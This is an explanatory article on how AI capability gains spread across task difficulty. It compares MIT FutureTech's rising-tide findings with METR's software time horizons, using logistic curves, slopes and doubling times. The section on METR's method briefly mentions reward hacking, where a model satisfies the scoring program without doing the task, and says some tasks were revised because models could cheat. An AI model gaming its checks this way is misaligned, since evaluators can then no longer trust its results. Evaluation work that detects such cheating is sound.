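# Rising-tide versus frontier-only AI progress: how capability gains spread across task difficulty

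## Two accounts of where AI progress lands

New AI models generally outperform the models they replace, but average performance can rise in more than one way. A new model may do a little better on every task, or it may succeed at a few tasks that earlier models failed and do no better on the rest. Researchers disagree about which pattern fits large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The answer affects how quickly AI could take over human work, and in what order.

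Two hypothetical accounting offices buy each new AI model as it comes out. In the first, AI gets slightly better at everything each year. Its payment reminders need fewer corrections, it matches more invoices to the right orders, and it makes a somewhat better attempt at the month-end accounts, though someone still has to check them. In the second, AI has handled reminders and invoices almost without error for some time, but nearly every attempt at the month-end accounts contains a mistake that forces the accountant to start again. A year later, a new model gets them right almost every time. Staff in the first office could have seen the gradual improvement coming, but those in the second had hardly any warning from last year's trials that AI would soon be able to do the month-end accounts.

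### Rising tide, crashing wave and frontier-only progress

The names for these two patterns come from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study in which the research group MIT FutureTech asked experienced workers to rate AI output on tasks from their own occupations. In a **rising tide**, success rates go up by similar amounts on short and long, easy and hard tasks. In a **crashing wave**, success jumps from rare to near-certain on a narrow band of tasks, and the band moves to harder tasks over time. Mertens and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, so progress may fall anywhere between them. In an interview with Murray for MIT's business school, published in *How will AI automation hit*, Matthias Mertens compared the difference to standing on a beach, where a wave suddenly knocks a few people over, while a tide raises the water around everyone.

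The beach picture doesn't show that the wave keeps moving. The wave affects only a narrow band of tasks at any moment, but over the years it can reach as many tasks as a tide does. AI now reliably does the tasks that the wave has already passed.

That last feature distinguishes the wave from **frontier-only progress**, which people often confuse with it. Frontier-only progress is concentrated in the hardest tasks, with little gain in reliability on routine ones. In another accounting office, for example, the new model might write a sound opinion on a tax question that only a senior partner could have answered before, but still attach the wrong invoice to one order in ten, as the old model did. David Rein, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, described something similar in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). He observed that models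 could answer International Mathematical Olympiad questions that very few people can do, yet often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight.

The table compares the three patterns with invented numbers. Each cell gives the old model's success rate, followed by its replacement's, on tasks that take a person the time shown at the top of the column.

| Pattern | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
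|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising tide | 75% → 83% | 69% → 79% | 62% → 73% | 55% → 67% |
| Crashing wave | over 99% → over 99% | 92% → over 99% | 8% → 92% | under 1% → 8% |
| Frontier-only progress | 85% → 86% | 70% → 72% | 30% → 55% | 5% → 30% |

The wave and frontier-only progress are hard to tell apart from the two right-hand columns alone, because in both cases AI begins to do things it could hardly do before. The left-hand columns show that one-hour tasks have become safe to hand over to AI under the wave, while under frontier-only progress AI still fails at them more than a quarter of the time, so an employer who needed dependable work on them last year is no better off.

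Frontier-only progress is a claim about change, so establishing it requires comparing successive models on the same routine tasks. A report of a brilliant model making a silly mistake can't establish this, because it describes one model at one moment. If routine and difficult work both improve, but from different starting points, models can keep making silly mistakes alongside brilliant work for years, even as the mistakes become steadily less frequent.

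### Human time as a measure of difficulty

All of these definitions require a scale of task difficulty and a standard of success. The **success rate** is the share of attempts that meet the standard. A program scores the results of most of METR's software tasks, whereas workers in the MIT study judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits. A 70% success rate in one setting therefore need not mean the same as 70% in the other.

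Both groups measure difficulty by **human time**, which is how long a competent person takes to do the task. The MIT study asked workers who knew the occupation how long each task would take. METR, wherever it can, pays skilled professionals to do its tasks while being timed, then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts (an average that one very slow person distorts less than the ordinary mean). It leaves out failed attempts because, according to Rein, people fail for many reasons that reveal little about the task, such as getting bored or never having used the necessary tool. The professionals also start each task without prior knowledge of the project. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its public results page, METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, since somebody who already knew the project would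 need less.

Human time is how long a task takes a person, so a task that takes a person two hours counts as a two-hour task even if a model finishes it in a few minutes.

Measuring difficulty by how long a task takes people gives a scale from seconds to days, wide enough to compare models released many years apart. An ordinary benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, covers a narrow range of difficulty, and models soon answer nearly everything in it. Researchers could instead ask people to rate difficulty from one to ten, or count how many people succeed, but Rein expects such measures to track mainly how much expertise a task requires, and expertise is where models already look strongest. Timing only people who have the expertise takes it out of the comparison. Rein suggests, speculatively, that what remains may be closer to the number of actions a task requires. Time is also practical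 because any manager knows roughly what an hour of work is worth.

Human completion time can still be a badly misleading measure of difficulty. A typist may need weeks to transcribe forty hours of clearly recorded interviews, even though the last minute of tape is no harder than the first. A mathematician who has the one idea a short proof depends on may finish it in fifteen minutes, while everyone else may be unable to prove it at all. Measured by human time, the transcription is hundreds of times more difficult than the proof.

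METR handles the transcription by requiring a task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This rule doesn't address the proof. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a milder version of that difficulty with Rein. He said that people who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand take about as long to do so as people who can solve a simple differential equation take to solve one, yet the equation is in some sense harder. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, takes the objection further. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and the essay questions whether it makes sense to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard.

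Human time is surely not the same thing as difficulty, but it can still be useful if it predicts where AI fails, which can be tested. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe two conditions to check. First, success should fall as human time grows. Over any range where it hardly falls, a model that moves from short tasks to long ones has gained very little. Second, equal multiples of time should mean the same thing everywhere, so that going from three minutes to thirty is as large an advance as going from thirty minutes to five hours. Both conditions can hold for one collection of tasks and fail for another. The Shannon example is evidence against a universal scale of difficulty, but it leaves open whether time works well enough for tasks such as ordinary programming.

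### Success curves and time horizons

A **success curve** plots a model's probability of success against the time a task takes a human. The time axis is logarithmic, so the distance from one minute to ten minutes is the same as the distance from one hour to ten hours. Each row of the table above contains two such curves, one for the old model and one for the new.

Each point on the curve is the model's average success rate over many different tasks of about the same length. An average of 50% could mean that the model always solves half of those tasks and never solves the others, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR finds that the actual pattern is between these two. An employer could separate the reliable tasks from the hopeless ones if the model always solved the same half, but would have to check everything if it had an even chance on each task.

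The **time horizon** summarizes the curve as the human time at which the model's success rate crosses a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In the table's wave, the new model's 50% horizon is between 10 and 100 hours. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned against the common assumption that any task shorter than the horizon can be delegated, pointing out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The success rate an employer requires is the **reliability threshold**, and at a high threshold the horizon may be far shorter than the one reported in the news.

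Plotting a curve against the time tasks take humans has another limit, which matters particularly for frontier-only progress. The curve can only show differences between short and long tasks. If a model improves greatly at short, deep proofs but not at all at short, dull errands, the curve shows a modest average gain on short tasks, because both kinds take humans about the same time. Researchers can detect the unevenness only if they separate the tasks by type before plotting.

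### Three questions that the debate runs together

Arguments about tides and waves usually contain three disagreements, which different evidence would settle.

*How steeply does success fall with difficulty?* This question concerns a single model at a single time. If the curve is steep, a fairly sharp boundary separates the tasks the model does dependably from those it cannot do. If the curve is flat, the model succeeds fairly often, and fails fairly often, at nearly every task length.

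Determining how the curve moves when models improve requires comparing at least two models, because even a precise measurement of one model's slope cannot establish how the curve will move. The curve may keep its slope as it moves, or it may tilt, so that short tasks gain more than long ones or the reverse. A steep curve that keeps its slope and moves toward longer tasks produces a crashing wave, and a flat curve that keeps its slope and rises produces a tide. Frontier-only progress requires performance on long tasks to improve while performance on short tasks stays roughly the same.

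Mertens and colleagues distinguish the "pace" of progress from its "shape", which includes both the steepness of the curve and the way it moves. Pace is independent of both. A tide can come in within a couple of years, and a wave can take decades to cross the range of office work. Mertens told Murray that gradual change leaves time to adapt. How much time depends on the measured pace, and a tide several times faster would remove most of it.

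Time horizons make these questions especially easy to mix up. On a very flat curve, a slight rise in success moves the 50% crossing far to the right. A horizon that doubles every few months can therefore look like a wave moving through the economy when success has risen only slightly. Mertens and colleagues point out that an almost flat curve could show an extremely short doubling time while virtually no additional work became automatable. To tell from a fast-growing horizon how much success has improved, one also needs to know the slope.

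Whether progress resembles a crashing wave or a rising tide determines how much warning workers get and whether moving to other work would help. A crashing wave gives little notice to the people it reaches, but those whose tasks are well beyond AI's current abilities are safe for a time. A rising tide can be seen coming but leaves few unaffected tasks to move to, which is why Mertens and colleagues call it a double-edged sword. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) says that a rising tide changes the question from when jobs disappear to how quickly tasks shift. Firms have to decide whether to build their procedures around people checking AI output or wait until checking becomes unnecessary. If progress is frontier-only, they could wait a long time for dependable routine work while AI grows steadily better at their most difficult problems. Forecasters have relied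 heavily on time horizons, which the LessWrong essay says were the main input to the timelines forecast of AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate what AI does on real work inside AI companies. METR has begun to test longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the central question about that update is how far progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

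## How the slope of a success curve decides which tasks gain

The same improvement in an AI model can look like a rising tide on one set of tasks and a crashing wave on another, depending on the slope of the success curve. The slope also explains why improvement may be slower on a test with a very fast doubling time than on a test with a moderate one.

### The logistic model

Percentages are awkward for tracking improvement because they stop at 0 and 100. A model that succeeds 60% of the time can gain 20 points, but a model at 95% can gain at most 5. Researchers therefore usually work in **log-odds**, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% success rate is 0 in log-odds, 80% is about 1.39, 90% is 2.20 and 99% is 4.60. Rates below 50% have the matching negative values, so 20% is −1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line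 in log-odds never predicts a success rate above 100% or below zero.

Mertens and colleagues describe the best models of each period with one equation:

log-odds of success = α + δ·(release date) + β·log10(human time)

The slope, β, is the change in log-odds when human time grows tenfold. It is normally negative, because longer tasks are harder. Release date is measured in years from a fixed starting date, and each year adds δ to the log-odds. Since δ is the same for every task length, it moves the whole curve by a **parallel shift**. The intercept, α, is the log-odds for a model released on the starting date on a task lasting one unit of time. Switching from minutes to hours changes α but not β or δ.

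METR fits the same kind of line to each model separately and uses the release date only afterwards, when it plots the horizons. METR's formula also uses natural logarithms, while Nguyen and Fithian use base 2 and the MIT study uses base 10, so anyone comparing published slopes has to convert them first. For example, a slope of −2 per tenfold increase in human time equals −0.60 per doubling. All the slopes below are per tenfold increase.

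To see what a shift does to the success rate itself, write p for the probability of success and L for the log-odds. Then p = 1/(1 + e^−L), and differentiating gives dp/dL = p·(1 − p). Log-odds rise by δ a year, so

gain in success rate per year = δ·p·(1 − p)

The factor p·(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. A model therefore gains about 25 times as many percentage points on a task it completes half the time as on one it completes 99% of the time.

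This formula leaves out the slope, which determines how many tasks have intermediate success rates. On a flat curve nearly all of them do, and their success rates rise together. On a steep curve only a narrow band of task lengths is in that range at any moment, while success rates on shorter tasks have little room left to rise and those on longer tasks have barely begun to improve.

### One shift on two curves

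Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour on each of two tests. The slope is −0.27 on the first test, close to the figure from the MIT study, and −2 on the second, roughly what METR's published horizons imply for some individual models. Suppose also that a new model raises the log-odds of success by 0.5 at every task length on both tests. The entries in the table are calculated from the equation above, not measured.

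| Slope | 1 minute | 1 hour | 60 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | 61.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 62.2% | 38.2% → 50.5% | 1 hour → 71 hours |
| −2 | 97.2% → 98.3% | 50.0% → 62.2% | 2.8% → 4.5% | 1 hour → 1.8 hours |

The same improvement in log-odds adds about 11, 12 and 12 points to the three tasks on the flat curve, which is a rising tide. On the steep curve it adds about 1, 12 and 2 points, so nearly all the visible progress is on tasks near one hour.

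A slope of −2 still doesn't make a very sharp wave. Going from 10% success to 90% takes 4.39 log-odds, so at that slope the band of tasks between those levels covers a 160-fold range of human time. In this example, it runs from about 5 minutes to about 12 hours. The invented wave in the first table of the previous section has a slope of about −4.9, and its band covers only an eightfold range. At a slope of −0.27, the band would cover sixteen powers of ten, far more than the whole range of human work.

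How fast a task's success rate rises depends only on δ. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/δ years, so if δ is 1 per year, the rise takes more than four years on either curve.

### Why doubling times from different tests are not comparable speeds

The horizon column is the most misleading part of the table, because the same shift multiplied the 50% horizon by 71 on the flat curve and by 1.8 on the steep one.

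The reason is easiest to see by holding the success level fixed, at 50% for instance. Each year adds δ to the log-odds. To bring the success rate back down to 50%, the task has to become longer by δ/|β| on the log10 scale, where |β| is the size of the slope without its minus sign. Doubling the human time is a step of log10(2), or 0.301, on that scale. So

doubling time = 0.301·|β|/δ

For their frontier models, Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of −0.308 and a δ of 0.411 a year. With these values, the formula gives a doubling time of 0.226 years, or 2.7 months, which matches the one they report. Kwa and colleagues at METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. The difference doesn't by itself show that AI is improving two and a half times as fast on ordinary office work as on software.

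The formula, however, implies faster improvement on METR's test. With a slope of −2, a seven-month doubling time requires a δ of about 1.03 a year, two and a half times the δ in the MIT study. At the 50% mark, this is a gain of about 26 points a year, against 10 in the MIT study. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated METR's slope at −1.08, which gives a δ of 0.56, still higher than the MIT study's. These conversions are rough because the two tests use different tasks and standards of success, so a unit of log-odds on one isn't strictly equivalent to a unit on the other. But they are enough to show that success rates can improve more slowly on the test with the shorter doubling time.

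When the curve is almost flat, the horizon can grow quickly while success rates barely change. If the slope is −0.01 and a year of progress adds 0.01 to the log-odds, the success rate on a one-hour task rises from 50% to 50.25%. The 50% horizon, however, grows tenfold, from one hour to ten, which is a doubling time of 3.6 months. An employer would not notice the difference. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates.

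A curve can also be flat in one place and steep in another. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming a straight line and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily. Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is therefore a much smaller advance inside that range than outside it.

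One way to check whether a jump in horizon is misleading is to compare the old and new models' success rates at two task lengths, the old model's horizon and the new model's. If the new model is only slightly better at both lengths, its longer horizon is due almost entirely to a flat success curve.

### Rotation

So far we have assumed that a new model adds the same log-odds at every task length. A change in the slope is called a **rotation**.

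In the rising-tide row of the previous section's invented table, each task gains about 0.5 log-odds. In the frontier-only row, the gains are about 0.1, 0.1, 1.0 and 2.1 log-odds as tasks lengthen from 6 minutes to 100 hours. Frontier-only progress along the time axis therefore rotates the success curve, making it flatter, because the difficult end rises and the easy end hardly moves.

Rotation can also go the other way, with short tasks gaining most. When Mertens and colleagues compared large models with small ones, the large models (over 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network) led by about 0.54 log-odds on one-minute tasks but by only about 0.26 on 1,000-minute tasks. Comparing newer models with older ones showed an almost parallel shift. The shape of the gain can therefore differ within a single dataset, depending on whether the improvement came from size or from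 a later release.

A single headline horizon is especially hard to interpret when the success curve rotates. If an old model has a slope of −2 and a one-hour horizon, and its replacement has a slope of −1 and a four-hour horizon, the 50% horizon has quadrupled. But the two curves cross at 15 minutes, and the new model is worse on tasks shorter than that. Its success rate on one-minute tasks is 92%, compared with 97% for the old model, and its 80% horizon is 10 minutes, down from 12. Straight lines with different slopes always cross, so a fitted rotation implies that the older model is better at some task length, though that length may be outside the range anyone has tested.

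Published horizons offer a quick test. Under a parallel shift, the 50% and 80% horizons grow by the same factor, and so the ratio between them stays constant. If the ratio rises, the curve has become flatter, and if it falls, the curve has become steeper. Since the two horizons are 1.39 log-odds apart, the ratio also gives the slope:

slope = −1.39/log10(h50/h80)

Here h50 and h80 are the two horizons. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for two OpenAI models released in 2025. For o3, h50 was 92 minutes and h80 was 20 minutes. For GPT-5, they were 137 and 25 minutes. The formula gives slopes of about −2.1 for o3 and −1.9 for GPT-5, so the change from o3 to GPT-5 is close to a parallel shift.

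The pattern is quite different for a later pair of models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. According to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew by only 40%. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon therefore rose by about three quarters. Taken at face value, this means the curve flattened and long tasks gained much more than short ones.

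The apparent rotation in Opus 4.6's success curve is unreliable because it depends on the model's failures on short tasks. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. By the ratio formula, the slope steepened from about −1.4 to beyond −2, and the apparent rotation disappeared.

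This odd result comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexplained failures there greatly worsen its fit. A flatter curve fits better, which moves the 80% crossing toward shorter tasks and the 50% crossing toward longer ones. The data do little to prevent the second shift, because METR's collection has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Lewis instead suggests that the collection combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and that success may fall more steeply within the longer set. A single curve fitted to both would then have a slope in between. Under either explanation, stray failures on trivial tasks can change a model's estimated horizon on day-long tasks.

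Errors in the human times also affect the ratio, because they flatten the fitted curve. METR's analysis suggests that a single person's time is often off by a factor of two or three. The choice of tasks matters too. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the collection, cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. If the true 80% horizon were ten times shorter, the true slope would be about −0.8 rather than −2. The ratio test is best reserved for a series of models measured in the same way, and a change between two neighbouring models is weak evidence.

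METR used individual results to compare ways of fitting the curve. It hid one family of related tasks at a time and predicted how models would do on it. Giving all models the same slope produced the best predictions. This favours parallel shifts, though it doesn't prove them, because a shared slope also predicts best when the slopes differ but the data are too noisy to estimate the differences.

The MIT study tested for rotation directly, by adding a term to the equation that lets the slope change with release date. The estimated change was 0.027 a year, with a standard error of 0.031, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But with a standard error that large, the true flattening could be almost 0.09 a year. Over the study's roughly two years of model releases, flattening at that rate would have removed more than half of the initial slope of about −0.3.

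### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

By definition, a rising tide raises success rates by similar amounts, but whether the amounts are similar depends on the unit. The next table shows the same change in four ways for the steep curve from the worked example (slope −2, shift 0.5).

| Measure of the gain | 1 minute | 1 hour | 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +1 | +12 | +2 |
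| Log-odds | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fall in the failure rate | 39% | 24% | 2% |
| Rise relative to the old success rate | 1% | 24% | 62% |

Which tasks gained most depends on the measure. In percentage points, the gain is concentrated around one-hour tasks, while in log-odds it is the same at every task length. Easy tasks had the largest proportional drop in failure rate, more than a third, and the hardest tasks had the largest proportional rise in success rate.

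Log-odds are arguably the most neutral scale. As Lewis explains, they work like chess ratings, where a given gain in rating raises the log-odds of winning by the same amount against any opponent. But Lewis's larger point is that a good scale for passing tests may not be good for measuring what people want from AI. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability. For scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to occasional ones might be worth more than any later improvement. An office that pays someone to correct errors should look at the failure rate, since the cost of corrections depends on it.

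The time horizon is a fifth scale, and it greatly stretches the top end. If each minute of horizon counted as equal progress, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis takes this as a sign that equal steps in the horizon are not equal steps in ability, which seems right. The logarithm of the horizon is a more sensible scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from its pattern of successes, without using human time, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons.

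The logarithm of the horizon also closely tracks a simpler measure, the share of all METR's tasks that a model gets right. Lewis finds that each extra 6 percentage points of overall score goes with about one doubling of the horizon. A rough calculation gives the same number. METR's tasks run from about a second to about 30 hours, a range of five powers of ten, and one doubling moves the curve by 0.301 of a power of ten. If the tasks are spread evenly on this logarithmic scale, each doubling moves the curve past about 6% of them.

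So we can't infer much from a smooth trend in horizons about which tasks improved. A LessWrong user called shash42 showed this in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) by calculating horizons from each model's overall accuracy alone, with the same slope for every model. This reproduced the familiar trend without any information about which tasks each model had solved. A METR employee replied in the comments that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve. They said it appears because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, overall scores have risen roughly in a straight line, and models consistently do worse on longer tasks. That is a good defence of the trend, but it also means that the trend alone can't distinguish tides from waves. Doing so requires each model's success rates broken down by task length.

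### Gains hidden by ceilings and floors

Even with that breakdown, a test can miss progress on easy tasks. A model that goes from 99% to 99.9% has eliminated nine tenths of its failures and gained 2.3 log-odds, but its success rate has risen by less than one percentage point. In a hundred attempts, the old model would fail about once and the new one would probably not fail at all, which is too small a difference to distinguish improvement from luck.

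Flawed tasks make this much worse. Suppose that 2% of the short tasks in a test are impossible to pass because the instructions are ambiguous or the scoring program has a bug. The same improvement then raises the measured success rate from 97.0% to 97.9%, and the measured gain shrinks from 2.3 log-odds to about 0.4. Long tasks, where the model still often fails because of its own limitations, would show nearly their full gain. A parallel shift would therefore look like frontier-only progress, with large gains on hard tasks and little gain on easy ones.

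One of the alternative fits in METR's note allows for such a ceiling by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the best model has a small predicted chance of failing a trivial task. METR based the rough size of this allowance on research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once or twice in 200 attempts. The allowance makes the curve less sensitive to stray failures, but it cannot make up for missing measurements. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar to each other. In the equation, this means assuming a parallel shift at success rates for which nobody has good data.

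The same thing happens in reverse on the hardest tasks. If a model's chance of success on month-long projects rises from 0.1% to 1%, the gain is again 2.3 log-odds, but on a test with twenty such projects the model will most likely complete none both times. Progress then seems to begin abruptly once the success rate is high enough for the test to detect. A test that is too easy for current models is also less reliable at the top of its range, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

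### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument before anyone proposed time horizons. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. They plotted performance against model scale rather than release date, but a crashing wave would produce the same pattern on a single task.

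Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo responded in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose the answer to an arithmetic problem has ten digits and the scorer accepts it only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 90% per digit the figure is 35%, at 95% it is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. Steady improvement in per-digit accuracy can therefore look like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores giving partial credit usually rose smoothly, and that larger test sets revealed small but real abilities in models that had seemed to have none.

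Mertens and colleagues mention this dispute as background, and their own study also uses a threshold. Workers rated answers from 1 to 9, and only a 7 or higher counted as success, so an answer that improved from 4 to 6 did not raise the success rate. Their curves are still nearly flat across task lengths, both at this threshold and at two stricter ones. Pass-or-fail scoring can therefore create a jump, but it doesn't always produce a steep curve.

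All-or-nothing scoring can be appropriate. An accountant who needs a correct ten-digit total has no use for nine correct digits, so for that purpose the jump from 11% to 90% is real. But the jump doesn't mean that nothing was improving beforehand, and anyone tracking accuracy on individual digits would have seen it coming.

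## Evidence from software tasks timed against human experts

METR's software tasks provide the longest record of how success curves have moved, covering models released between 2019 and late 2026. Success falls fairly steeply as tasks take humans longer, and newer models have mostly shifted the curve toward longer tasks without clearly changing its slope. This pattern is a crashing wave, but a broad one. Among the tasks that AI gets right between 10% and 90% of the time at any given moment, the longest take humans about 200 times as long as the shortest.

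### How METR measures a time horizon

The collection that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six are very short software tasks, 157 come from a broader set called HCAST, and five are machine-learning problems from a set called RE-Bench. One task might ask for a particular function in a program, and another for a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Each comes with written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a scoring program.

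Paid professionals attempt the tasks first. METR says they have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and work as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically try each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable time, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

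Before testing a model, METR tries it on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes the results back to it. The model then makes six to eight separate attempts at each task, working alone within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. The scoring program marks each attempt pass or fail, and reviewers check for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing what the task asked.

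Finally, METR fits one success curve per model:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases. METR fits h and β to the recorded passes and failures, then reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. Multiplying β by −2.303 gives the slope per tenfold increase in human time.

METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so that near-copies of one problem don't dominate the fit. It estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times on randomly redrawn families, tasks and attempts.

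Both horizons therefore come from one smooth curve, which can differ from the model's actual success rate at a particular task length. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original study. It succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and on none at tasks of two to four hours, yet its fitted 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, so a few results there could change the horizon considerably.

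### Longer tasks and shorter doubling times

Kwa and colleagues began in March 2025 with 170 tasks. They estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, from roughly two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In early 2026, METR replaced this collection with Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

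The human times for those long tasks are weak, however, because most are estimates. METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks, and on 6 of the 14 in the older collection. Where METR has both an estimate and a measured time, it finds that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily take two hours or 32.

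Changing the tasks also changed the trend, even over the same period.

| Collection and period | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Original tasks, from 2019 | 196 days |
| Original tasks, from 2023 | 165 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2023 | 131 days |
| Original tasks, from 2024 | 109 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2024 | 89 days |

METR re-tested 14 models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It also changed the software that runs the tests, which matters less overall but can affect individual models. On the original tasks, the new software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78.

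By then the strongest models were passing most of the collection. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. It also added tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse than people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time in that report is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is much shorter than the original seven months but longer than the 89 days METR had already found for models released since 2024, so it doesn't by itself show a further acceleration.

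### How steep the curves are

In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. The ratio between them is 13.8, and −1.39/log10(13.8) gives a slope of about −1.2, much flatter than GPT-5's −1.9 or o3's −2.1. But most of the difference disappears under other reasonable ways of analysing the same attempts. The slopes in this table are calculated from METR's horizons.

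| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | −1.2 |
| After a correction in March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | −1.4 |
| Corrected, and adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | −1.8 |
| The same, without public tasks | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | −1.9 |
| One slope for all models, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | −1.9 |

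The March correction removed a penalty on steep curves from METR's fitting program. Statisticians often use such penalties to avoid fitting noise, but METR had included this one by mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon.

Errors in the human times flatten the curve too. If METR lists some one-hour tasks as four hours and others as fifteen minutes, a model's successes on the first group make it look better at four-hour work, and its failures on the second make it look worse at fifteen-minute work. METR could not remove these errors without knowing the true times, so it added more random error, recorded how the horizons changed as the error grew, and extrapolated back to no error. METR warns against relying on the exact results because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes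 had no effect on the 50% horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

A slope of about −1.9 is probably the best single figure for these tasks. Mertens and colleagues got −1.08 from METR's results, but their equation describes each model only by its release date. Differences in ability that the date doesn't capture make the fall in success look less steep, which may explain part of the gap.

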